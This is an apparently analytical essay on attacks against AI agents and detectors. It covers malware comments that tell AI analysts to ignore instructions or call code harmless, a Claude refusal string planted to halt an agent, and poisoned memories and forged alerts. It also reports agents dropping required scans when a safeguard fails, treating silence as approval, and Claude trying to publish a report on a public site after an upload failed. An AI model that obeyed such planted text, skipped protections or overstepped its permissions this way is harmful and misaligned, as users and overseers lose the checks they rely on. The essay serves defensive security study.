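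These attacks also combine the two kinds of harm that were separate in the invoice examples. Stopping the AI analyst is an availability attack, but it does little for the malware author unless the file then gets through, which happens if the rest of the system treats a refusal as a clean result. In that case, too much caution in one component makes the whole system less cautious. The saboteur who wants to delay a supplier's payment has an easier task, because they only need the agent to stop. ESET mentions a possible attack closer to the saboteur's, in which malware causes delays by steering an AI agent toward actions that require human review.

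Removing comments before the model reads a file would help only partly. Another reader of Schneier's post noted that a model also reads variable names, which are only labels to the computer. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, a post from October 2026, is about a script full of functions with alarming names. (A fingerprinting script collects details of a visitor's browser to recognize it later.) The names again bring up a forbidden topic, but an analyst can't simply delete them, because the rest of the code refers to the functions by name.

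### Malware that calls itself harmless

Some malware authors try to reassure the AI analyst instead of alarming it. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has tracked both approaches as "AI-analysis evasion". *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces them through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs.

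The earliest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In an opening comment, its developer tells AI systems that they don't need to analyze the file and that it just generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so. This is a crude form of routine disguise, since the developer labels dangerous code as a beginner's exercise without changing the code itself.

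Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts, written by at least four different actors. This copying doesn't show that the comment works, since adding its two lines does a script no harm even if every model ignores them.

Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, describes other malware developers using "template spraying", a more advanced method that targets specific language models. MANTLEMAZE, another of the four families, also abuses flawed drivers to disable security software from inside the core of the operating system. Its developers treat misleading an AI analyst as an extra precaution rather than the main defense.

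Cadieux applies the 35% figure to the techniques in general, but Fetterman gives it for the best ones, so the average is presumably lower. The figure also counts outcomes that favored the attacker, rather than refusals specifically. A model can help an attacker by being too trusting, as when it believes FRUITSHELL's comment, or too cautious, as when it stops at a request for a nuclear weapon. A single percentage for both kinds of failure wouldn't show how often caution was the weakness.

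A rate of 35% is still high for a trick that takes no effort. A company could try to reduce it by having three models read each file and treating the file as suspicious if any of them flags it. The models would probably tend to fail together, though, because all three would read the same comment, and the invented court orders described in the previous section carried over from one developer's model to another's. If they failed independently, all three would fail only about 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.043). A conventional scanner is a better second check because it fails for different reasons.

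Earlier attempts seem to have been less polished. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) examined a malware sample with a prompt telling AI models to ignore all their previous instructions. The sample looked like an experiment or an isolated component, and the attack failed against some models. ESET gives two more examples from attacks on public code collections. In the campaign that included Hades, the security company StepSecurity found a prompt telling the model to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean. Another package repeated a single phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the limited amount of text a model can take in at once before it reached the malicious part. This trick needs no forbidden topic or lie about the code, and it depends on the model's input limit rather than its caution.

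Talos's 84 samples can't be used to estimate how common these attacks are, because they include only files that the group's searches could find. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the group's toolkit searches information about files, such as extracted text and antivirus labels, with up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysts.

The same limit affects one of Fetterman's conclusions, that defenders can always detect these messages because attackers have to write them in plain text. This holds for a comment that begins by addressing an AI. It is less convincing for a comment that addresses nobody and falsely describes the code below it as confidential information, a pretense that ESET's article suggests attackers might try. A filter would have trouble telling that plain-text comment from a genuine notice.

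Fetterman's main advice is to treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. An analyst that follows this rule will read FRUITSHELL's comment as a claim about the code and find it false, which is a reason for suspicion. The rule offers less protection against GuardBreaker, because a safety filter may stop the analysis over the text's topic, however the model interprets the text.

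### A test string that stopped Claude

Until the spring of 2026, anyone could stop Anthropic's Claude models with a fixed string of characters. From the Claude 4 models onward, Anthropic's safety classifiers could cut off a response partway through without explanation. Developers needed to test whether their software could handle this, so Anthropic published the string, which caused such a refusal every time. Antivirus companies similarly use EICAR, a harmless file that their scanners flag on purpose.

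The string also worked when it came from someone else. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an attacker could put it, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and shared chats. In any of these, it could halt work that depended on Claude, such as reviewing code or sorting customer requests. A user could also include it in their own messages to stop a Claude-based moderator from checking them. Since only Claude responded to the string, it revealed whether a service was using Claude.

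A single copy of the string could cause many refusals, because many applications resend the earlier conversation with each new request. The string would then stop every later response until someone removed it from the history. Frichette considers this a risk in how developers connect Claude to untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude. That seems a little generous, since the classifier could have been designed to accept the string only from a developer's test account.

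*The Refusal String Attack* describes such an attack on its author, clawtom, an AI agent built on Claude that edited Wikipedia. Someone pasted the string onto the agent's talk page, where Wikipedia editors leave one another messages, with a remark about testing the Claude kill switch. From then on, the agent's session ended every time its scheduled program fetched the page.

Finding the cause took twelve hours. The session produced no error message, so it looked like a task that had run out of time or hit a bug. The logs showed violations of the usage policy, but these looked like misbehavior by the agent rather than an attack on it. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task didn't help because, according to clawtom, earlier runs had left the string in the agent's context, the stored text that the model reads at each step. The operator cleared the context and added code that replaces the string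 before the model sees it.

Anthropic had changed the behavior by May 2026, and the string no longer has this effect.

Claude refused because the classifier detected one exact sequence of random-looking characters, not because the text was unfamiliar. A detector that measures average surprise would probably give the sequence a high score, but another string of the same length and appearance would not have affected Claude. The case therefore provides no evidence about novelty-triggered caution. It does show how little an attacker needs when a stop is guaranteed, since whoever edited the talk page did not have to persuade the model of anything or run any searches. If the invoice agent had run on Claude, a fraudster could have stopped it in the same way by copying one line into a footer.

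### How cardboard boxes can stop a driverless car

A driverless car can stop for an object that is neither dangerous nor forbidden. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in the behavioral planner, the software that decides whether to keep going, stop, turn or change lanes after other parts have worked out what surrounds the car. The attackers they considered can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles beside the road or another car that obeys the traffic rules. They cannot tamper with the car's software and may not block the road.

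Wan and colleagues expected planners to be vulnerable because a crash harms a company much more than a needless stop does. One fatal accident can bring lawsuits and end a business. The same imbalance lowered the best threshold in the invoice model and made the largest payments the easiest to block.

One flaw they found in Apollo, an open-source driving system, is in how the planner calculates whether a lane is clear. The planner starts with the positions of the two lane boundaries. For each stationary object on the left, it adds a safety margin of 0.4 meters to the object's right edge. If the result lies inside the lane, it becomes the new left limit of the space where the car can drive. The planner does the same for objects on the right, then subtracts one limit from the other. If the remaining width is less than the car's width of 2.11 meters, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

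The flaw is that an object outside the lane can still narrow it. Take a city lane that is 2.8 meters wide, an invented figure, with boxes standing at the same point along the road:

| Boxes | Width the planner calculates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 m | Drive |
| One, touching the edge of the lane from outside | 2.4 m | Drive |
| One on each side, both touching the edge from outside | 2.0 m | Lane blocked |
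| One on each side, both 10 cm outside the lane | 2.2 m | Drive |

The full 2.8 meters are free in all four cases, so the car has nearly 70 centimeters to spare. Two boxes make the planner give up only if they stand within about 5 centimeters of the lane and the lane is narrower than 2.91 meters, the car's width plus two margins. An attacker would have to choose the street and place the boxes with some care, but the boxes would not look like an attack.

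Halving the margin to 0.2 meters would let the car through this lane, because the planner would then calculate a width of 2.4 meters with a box on each side. It would also let the car pass closer to everything else, including objects whose positions the sensors had measured slightly wrong.

Wan and colleagues built a program called PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically. It has to distinguish excessive caution from sensible caution, such as stopping for a box in the middle of the lane, so they wrote planning invariants, which are rules for when the planner has no good reason to abandon a decision. For example, a car following its lane should not stop because of objects that are entirely off the road. PlanFuzz generates only objects that satisfy these rules and normal driving practice, so if the planner still abandons its decision, the program has found a flaw.

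Searching at random would be slow because the planner's decision reveals little about which scenes to try next. The planner drives on whether a box nearly blocks the lane or sits on the far side of the street. PlanFuzz therefore uses the planner's code to measure how close the planner came to changing its decision. In the Apollo example, a suitable measure would be the calculated width minus 2.11 meters. A scene with a difference of 0.29 meters is more promising than one with a difference of 0.69. The program keeps the promising scenes, varies them and tests them again. The step-by-step attacks on image detectors work in a similar way.

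Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to test three planners from two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware, starting from 11,912 simulated scenes in eight kinds of driving situation. The tool found nine previously unreported flaws, at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. A manual check found no false alarms. When the researchers replaced key parts of PlanFuzz with simpler ones, the search took more than 3.5 times as long on average or failed.

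The researchers then staged three attacks using simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles. Boxes and parked bicycles that were completely off the road made the car stop permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty intersection. In another attack, the car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was staying in its lane.

These tests did not involve commercial robotaxis on public streets, and PlanFuzz needs access to the planner's code, which outsiders lack for most companies' cars. Still, there are signs of similar behavior on real roads. A video shows a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The car requested help from remote operators twice, which made matters worse, and a team had to drive out to it. Waymo published no explanation, but Wan and colleagues suspect the planner was at fault,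 because the car's display showed it had detected its surroundings correctly.

The trigger in the Apollo example is distance, not novelty. Cardboard boxes are familiar objects, and the planner would react the same way however many it had encountered, because a programmer wrote the 0.4-meter margin into its code. The planner reduces a complicated scene to one number, compares it with a threshold, and has no later step that checks whether stopping makes sense on an empty road. A novelty score used in the same way would be open to the same kind of search, and PlanFuzz shows that a program can carry out that search.

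### Traffic cones and dark traffic lights

Protesters in San Francisco used a simpler method to stop driverless cars, placing traffic cones on their hoods. The group Safe Street Rebel began doing this to Waymo and Cruise cars in July 2023, and each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The group opposed the companies' plans to expand their paid services in the city, but California's regulator approved the expansion that August.

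This was a real availability attack, and it needed no technical knowledge. It is also a better example of spurious novelty than any of the malware cases, because cones are familiar to a driverless car but a cone on its own hood is not, and it poses little danger there. But it isn't clear from the cars' behavior why they stopped. They may have detected an unfamiliar scene, or they may have followed an ordinary rule against moving when something is directly in front of the windshield or blocks a sensor. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by putting common and strange objects of the same size on the hood.

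The clearest case of caution in an unusual situation involved no attacker. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit a large part of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars stalled at intersections, some blocking other traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

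Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was small. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

The trigger here is close to novelty, because a dark traffic light is rare and ambiguous, and some cars responded by asking a person. It is not a pure example, since Waymo had foreseen dark lights and programmed a response to them. Each request was reasonable on its own. The trouble came from many cars meeting the same unusual condition at once, which tests on a single car would not reveal. To repeat the effect, an adversary would only need to create one unusual condition that many cars encounter together, without fooling any car about its surroundings.

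## How dangerous situations pass as routine

Dangerous activity can get past a novelty trigger if it resembles normal activity, if an attacker gradually changes what the system counts as normal, or if the agent sees something strange and carries on anyway. The oldest evidence comes from security software that measured novelty directly. Most of the recent evidence comes from language-model agents without a novelty score, so it shows only whether the agents themselves object to something out of place.

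### Attacks that copy normal behavior

An intrusion detector is software that looks for signs of a break-in on a computer or network. One kind watches a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. During a learning period, the detector stores every run of six consecutive calls that the program makes in normal use. Afterwards it computes a novelty score by counting the runs that don't match any stored one. A mail program that suddenly rewrites a file, opens a network connection and starts a new process will score high.

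*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed how an attacker can keep the score low. Wagner and Soto assumed the attacker had already taken over a program, since the takeover itself often leaves no trace in the program's calls. They also assumed the attacker knew roughly what the detector had stored, because the same software behaves much the same on different machines. The attacker then looks for a sequence that contains the harmful calls but consists entirely of stored runs. Harmless calls, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, fill the gaps. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as filler, and they rewrote an existing attack so that pH, a real detector, did not detect it.

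The same trick would work on a detector that stored pairs of consecutive actions by the invoice agent. Suppose its records include "change bank details, write a note" and "write a note, pay", but not "change bank details, pay". The agent would set off an alarm if it changed the details and paid immediately afterwards. If it wrote a note in between, every pair would be familiar, and the money would go to the thief without an alarm.

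Most detectors of the time also ignored each call's arguments, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file. Later detectors examined arguments too, but a detector scores only the features its designer chose, and an attacker is free to change the rest. Some harm needs no unusual calls. Wagner and Soto imagined, for example, a hijacked mail program that changed "is" to "isn't" in every third message from a company's chief executive.

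### Web pages that ask for one more step

Web agents fill in forms and click buttons in a browser on a user's behalf. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether social engineering, which relies on persuasion rather than technical flaws, works on these agents. They built pages for shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email, and added a harmful request to each. They combined four kinds of request with five kinds of lure, and varied how well the request fitted the user's goal and the facts the agent already had. They ran the resulting 500 tasks on five open-source agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o.

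The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, but success depended on what the page wanted.

| Request | Average success |
|---|---|
| Grant a permission, such as camera or location access | 80.9% |
| Give personal details, such as a home address | 72.0% |
| Download an untrusted file | 69.9% |
| Give sensitive data, such as a card number | 56.4% |

Agents refused most often when a page asked for sensitive data. They rarely objected to granting a permission, which looks like an ordinary step on many websites. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' built-in safeguards react to openly sensitive requests but often overlook harmful steps that fit the workflow. The most effective lure, at 76.0%, presented the harmful request as the next step of the task. Urgency, a classic warning sign of fraud, was the least effective lure on average, at 62.6%, but the most effective against one framework.

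A smaller experiment varied only the wording at the end of a course registration form. The attack succeeded in 78.4% of runs with text describing the extra steps as a way to complete the user's registration, and in 48.4% with text about a different course. With no added text, the harmful request alone still succeeded in 55.0% of runs. The percentages suggest about 12 runs per framework, or 60 per wording. The gap between 48.4% and 55.0% would then be about four runs and could easily be due to chance.

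Some tasks included a visible sign of forgery, such as a misspelled web address for the user's bank when the agent knew the real one. When the request seemed to fit the user's goal, attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time with such a sign and 75.2% without one. They succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when the request conflicted with the goal. These agents were much better at noticing that a request didn't fit the task than that a page was fake, and a request to pay a fake invoice fits the task of an agent that pays invoices.

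On copies of 26 real websites, success was 12.4 points lower, mainly because the agents had trouble operating the more complicated pages.

Wu and colleagues propose a defense called Supervisor, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. It compares the page with facts the agent already has, such as the correct address for a reply. It also uses the user's request to determine which kinds of action and data the task needs, and blocks anything else. Supervisor cut the success of attacks by 78.1% on average. With it, the agents completed 79.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 81.7%, and took 7.7% longer. Adding general safety warnings to the agent's prompt was the least effective of the five defenses compared.

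Supervisor missed contradictions on pages with a lot of text. It also struggled with vague goals: if the user only said to complete a form, it could treat anything on the form as part of the task. Its limit on actions would do little to protect the invoice agent, which needs permission to send money. Only checking the payment details against the bank account on file could expose the thief. Wu and colleagues did not test the defense against attackers who adapt to it.

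### Forged alerts that look native

*MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer than GPT-4o, as agents that work from images such as screenshots. It inserted forged system alerts, permission dialogs and administrative notices into 1,083 recorded tasks, with each forgery designed to resemble the software around it. On average, the models followed the forgery in 55.2% of cases. The highest rate was 87.96%, for GLM-4.6V on video tasks. GPT-5 followed 44% of the forgeries on web pages and 75% of those on a computer desktop.

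Some prompts had told the agents to handle dialogs on their own, which may have encouraged them to comply. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a neutral prompt that told the agents to treat anything on the screen as evidence rather than as an instruction. The average fell only to 50.6%. Without forgeries, the agents completed 84% of the tasks, so the tasks were not the main difficulty.

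For web, desktop and phone tasks, an attack counted as successful if the model chose to click within the forged element. Nobody carried out the click, so the rates do not measure actual damage. A model could also look safe if it accepted the false instruction but missed the target. Wang and colleagues therefore reported a broader measure that adds these misses and cases where the agent abandoned its real task. This measure, which combines integrity and availability failures, raised the figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks from 43% to 79%.

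### Detectors that learn the wrong normal

Prices, customers and software change, so a detector with a fixed definition of normal raises more and more false alarms. Many detectors keep learning from the inputs they accept, which lets an attacker shift what they treat as normal. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a simple case in which a detector accepts anything within a fixed distance of the average of its past data. The attacker keeps supplying inputs that pull this average toward the input they eventually want accepted.

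Suppose the invoice agent expects a monthly bill of 1,000 from a supplier and pays any bill up to 100 above the expected amount without checking it. After each payment, it moves its expectation a fifth of the way toward the amount it paid. A bill for 1,500 would make it stop. Instead, a dishonest supplier charges exactly 100 more than the expected amount each month, which raises the expectation by 20 each time.

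| Month | Amount the agent expects | Highest bill it pays without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,020 | 1,120 |
| 11 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| 21 | 1,400 | 1,500 |

In general, if the margin is m and the agent moves its expectation by a fraction w of the difference, each bill raises the expectation by w × m. Before the agent will accept a bill D above the original amount, the supplier must send (D − m) / (w × m) smaller ones. Here that is (500 − 100) / 20, or 20 bills. None of the bills looks unusual to the agent, but by the end of month 21 it has overpaid by 6,300.

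Slower learning delays the attack: if the agent moved its expectation only a tenth of the way toward each new bill, the supplier would need 40 bills. But slower learning also makes the agent stop paying honest suppliers. If an honest supplier's bills rise by 15 a month, the gap between bill and expectation levels off at 15 divided by the fraction the expectation moves each time. At the faster rate the gap is 75, which is within the margin. At the slower rate it would approach 150, and the agent would stop paying within a year.

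*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies this kind of attack on a detector for internet traffic. The detector looks for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim, and each week it learns from the previous week's data, leaving out anything it flagged. It uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the data vary most, treats variation in those directions as normal, and raises an alarm when the remaining variation is large. The attacker adds junk traffic along the route they plan to flood, mostly when the route is already busy. Traffic on the route then varies more, the detector learns to treat this variation as normal, and the later flood fits the pattern.

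Before the attack, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker increased traffic on the route by 5% each week, it missed 50% after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. The detector filtered out only about 5% of the junk traffic under the slower schedules. To reach 50% in a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%, which is easier to notice. The tests of the gradual attack used simulated traffic because the real data changed too much from week to week for the detector to work reliably. The simulation should have made detection easier.

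The ANTIDOTE detector uses medians to measure spread, in place of measures that a few extreme values can distort. For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 90, for example, the mean is 27.2 but the median is 12. According to Nelson, 10% of junk traffic greatly weakened the original detector but barely affected ANTIDOTE. But medians protect a detector only while most of its data has not been manipulated. The dishonest supplier writes every bill the agent uses to learn what to expect, so the median would rise too.

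An attacker can also make a system too cautious. Nelson made a spam filter unusable by controlling 1% of the messages it learned from, which led it to treat legitimate mail as spam. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more recent version, aimed at a defense that writes its own security policies after seeing an attack. The attacker only has to carry out a real attack, without altering the stored policies. The defense then writes a policy that blocks the attack but also keeps the agent from doing legitimate work.

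### False memories of past success

Many agents save notes from their work, and software retrieves the relevant ones at the start of each new session. If an agent saves something from text that an attacker planted, the note can affect what the agent does much later, in sessions where the attacker plays no part. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an attacker who controls only a document, message or service that the agent reads, and who cannot change the user's requests, the memory software or the results of later tool use.

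*MemoryGraft* (2025) uses ordinary-looking documentation to plant false records of successful work in an agent's memory. Agents search their memory for past cases that resemble the current one, and a few planted records made up a large share of what they found. The agents then copied unsafe shortcuts from these records, such as skipping validation or reusing outdated results. The effect lasts until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory. In *AgentLAB*'s (2026) memory attack, an agent reads routine emails, code or product pages and stores hidden text from them as the user's preferences. These false preferences later justify a request the agent would normally refuse.

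These studies measured what agents did, not novelty scores. But a planted record could greatly change a novelty score based on comparing each situation with stored cases. Suppose the score is the distance to the most similar record, and a first payment to a foreign account scores 0.9. One false record of a similar payment that went well could lower the score to 0.1. One entry is enough here because only the closest record counts, whereas the dishonest supplier needed 20 bills because the agent averaged them. The designer could require several similar records, and the attacker would then have to plant several.

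Agents that store only what seems important are harder to attack. *MemPoison* (2026) explains that earlier attacks fail against such agents and presents one that works. The attack combines the malicious content and its trigger in one statement, so the memory software is less likely to discard part of it as irrelevant. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes many earlier attacks for assuming direct access to the memory or the user's account. It instead considers false information that arrives through an agent's ordinary tools, the only access the invoice agent's adversary has.

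*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identified four routes by which text enters an agent's memory. It found that agents that save and retrieve notes more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defenses against prompt injection do not cover attacks through memory. Memory is hard to defend partly because the record of where text came from can get lost, so a sentence from a stranger's email may later look like the agent's own note.

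### Agents that see something strange and carry on

A novelty trigger that relies on the agent's own judgment works only if the agent attends to what it sees. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting each task's complete solution where the agent would come across it. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, the help text listed a command described as returning the complete solution.

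| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | over 90% | under 7% |

A model might leave such a file alone because using it would be cheating, and counting commands cannot rule this out. But other results suggest that inattention matters too. Giving the agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to open a solution they had seen, although it gave them no new reason to be honest. When one model was made to reason more, it opened the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 11%.

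Practice may also narrow an agent's attention. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. The copy trained on AppWorld completed more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt (44.2% vs. 34.5%) but used the solution command less often (3.7% vs. 6.3%).

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied changes that agents could not ignore. Their program, AGNI, examines how a model solved a command-line task and finds an assumption behind the solution, such as that it can write to a certain folder. It then changes the environment so that the assumption is false but the task can still be solved. Average success across seven models fell on three sets of tasks, from 84.1% to 53.4%, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

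The models differed more in how they responded to the change than in whether they noticed it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized it in about 80% of runs on the first set, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. A model based on GPT-5.5 classified the runs, which might have favored GPT-5.5. Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. In AgentAbstain, agents likewise often saw evidence of real danger and went ahead anyway.

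After ordinary training, a small model still failed most tasks whose environments had been changed. Singh and colleagues trained it on more command-line tasks, which raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When half the training tasks had changed environments, its success rate on new changed tasks rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%.

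None of these changes was dangerous, and the right response was to finish the task another way. A real danger may be harder to notice. The agents noticed the read-only folder because it blocked their work, but a payment to a thief's bank account goes through just as a payment to the supplier's would.

### When absurd arguments work

A Microsoft experiment suggests that an attacker may sometimes do better by being strange. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had a language model invent about 30,000 negotiating strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects such as sea levels or Soviet history. A buyer agent used the strategies to bargain for coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. The buyer might cite an invented treaty on coffee prices, or claim that its payment software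 had reached a mathematical limit.

GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. In 1,000 rounds between two GPT-5 agents without special strategies, neither side took a loss. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training covers mainly the tricks that work on people, because people write the training data, judge what counts as a threat and test the models. The models recognized and resisted familiar bargaining tactics, but they had no learned response to absurd claims and tended to accept their premises.

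This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A true loss rate of up to about 0.3% could produce no losses in 1,000 rounds, so the rates for the two larger models are not far above what ordinary bargaining might give. Huang and colleagues report no loss rate for Qwen3-4B without the strategies, and a small model might make bad deals even with a polite buyer. A better test would compare absurd arguments with ordinary ones that push equally hard for the same price. Even a 0.5% loss rate would matter to a company whose agent makes thousands of deals.

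If the explanation is right, unfamiliarity can weaken a model's trained caution instead of triggering it. A separate novelty detector would probably flag a treaty on coffee prices, but it could miss an extra field at the end of an ordinary form. An agent that overlooks strange things should also be harder to stall with a strange invoice footer, but adding a detector to make up for its inattention would give the saboteur a new target.

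## What happens after the agent stops

When an agent stops out of caution, it can refuse the task, wait, ask a person or hand the work to a simpler system. The designer's choice among these fallbacks largely determines what an attacker gains from a false alarm. The studies in this section examined permission prompts, broken or exhausted safety checks and simulated alarms. None used novelty to cause the stop, but an agent that stops at an unfamiliar invoice needs the same kinds of fallback.

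### Four fallbacks

If an agent flatly refuses, the user loses the whole task, which is all a saboteur wants. A refusal can also help an attacker cause harm, for example when a malware scanner treats a refusal as a clean result. Some coding agents therefore try another way after a refusal. When the automatic check in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, and the agent usually needs only one retry after such a mistake.

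OpenAI's Codex works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed approval. A second agent reviewed these and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in the other three. A saboteur gains little from a refusal that the agent can work around, but the invoice agent often has no alternative, because only a payment will settle the bill.

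When an agent stops and waits for an answer, the delay can do harm, and some people may stand to gain from it. The agent also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. If it goes ahead by default, an attacker only has to wait. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents in automatically generated scenarios, recorded agents that treated delay or silence as approval and then made a final high-impact decision.

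Asking a person limits the damage from a single false alarm, since a clerk can glance at a correct invoice with a strange footer and pay it. But each request takes up the clerk's time and can delay everyone else who needs it, as happened when too many Waymo cars requested confirmation at once and stalled. A thief also benefits if the clerk approves requests without reading them.

Handing over to a simpler system is safest when that system can do very little. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, still lets a robot whose authorization check fails take a few emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. If the simpler system has the same powers as the main one but fewer checks, an attacker who can't fool the main system may gain by disabling it.

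Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested this with seven language models. In one kind of task, the agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. The attacker makes the scanner unavailable, for example by using up a request quota that several programs share, and the agent may then upload the report unscanned. Agents dropped a required protection in 41 of 249 runs (16%) when the fault affected the protective service, and in 9 of 247 (4%) when it occurred at random. They still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed that a protection had been dropped.

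Something similar happened inside Anthropic without an attacker. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check blocked the attempt.

### When the safety check doesn't finish

A guardrail that crashes or times out returns no verdict, so the surrounding system must either let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

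Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found that the check allows the action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would block the action if a check crashed, but neither takes effect because the program has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval.

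According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, Claude Code denies an action when the company's server reviews it but returns no verdict, for instance because the review timed out. It may end the agent's turn after ten such failures in a row.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* examined 40 agent systems and found 146 cases of fail-open handling in 30 of them. One, STORM, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and accepts any reply that doesn't begin with "No", so even a lowercase "no" approves the topic. Only 23 of the 146 cases were technically exploitable, though, and rejecting the invalid reply would not have fully prevented any of those attacks.

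*From Shield to Target*, released in June 2026, describes a way to make guardrails run out of time. The attacker puts text resembling a safety checklist in a web page or file, and the guardrail keeps working through it instead of reaching a verdict. The text has this effect because it resembles the guardrail's own task, not because it is novel. Guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In tests on complete agents, the delay reached 148 times the normal one, and a single check took more than 12 minutes. Other agents that shared the guardrail waited about two minutes, although their own work was fine.

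A time limit on each check ends the delay, but the system must then either fail open or fail closed. Without an attack, an agent completed five of ten shopping tasks on a test website. Under attack, with a 30-second limit per check, it completed six if the system failed open and three if it failed closed. Ten tasks are too few to conclude much from that difference. The counts of individual actions are more informative, with the fail-closed system blocking 34 of 55 actions. In one task on the fail-open system, ten checks timed out, and the agent filled in payment details and placed the order without a review. In a separate test, an exhausted guardrail passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

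The same planted text can therefore help either a saboteur or a thief, depending on the defender's setting. The thief must also get the agent to attempt something harmful, because removing the check doesn't do that. Using a more capable model may not help, since stronger models tended to follow the planted checklist more faithfully and reason for longer.

Some attacks slow an agent without triggering its caution. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) leads an agent to a web page with a long mathematical or logical problem, which the agent works on before returning to its task. The agent used up to ten times as many reasoning tokens but completed its tasks about as accurately as before. The attack is designed to preserve accuracy because a wrong action could trigger a refusal or another safeguard and end the delay early. A defender can cap the agent's reasoning without having to decide whether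 to run an unchecked action, though this somewhat hurts performance on hard, legitimate tasks. Puzzles also have little effect on guardrails, which treat them as material to inspect. In *From Shield to Target*, six earlier slowdown methods lengthened the guardrail's reasoning by at most 20%.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, which is known as approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

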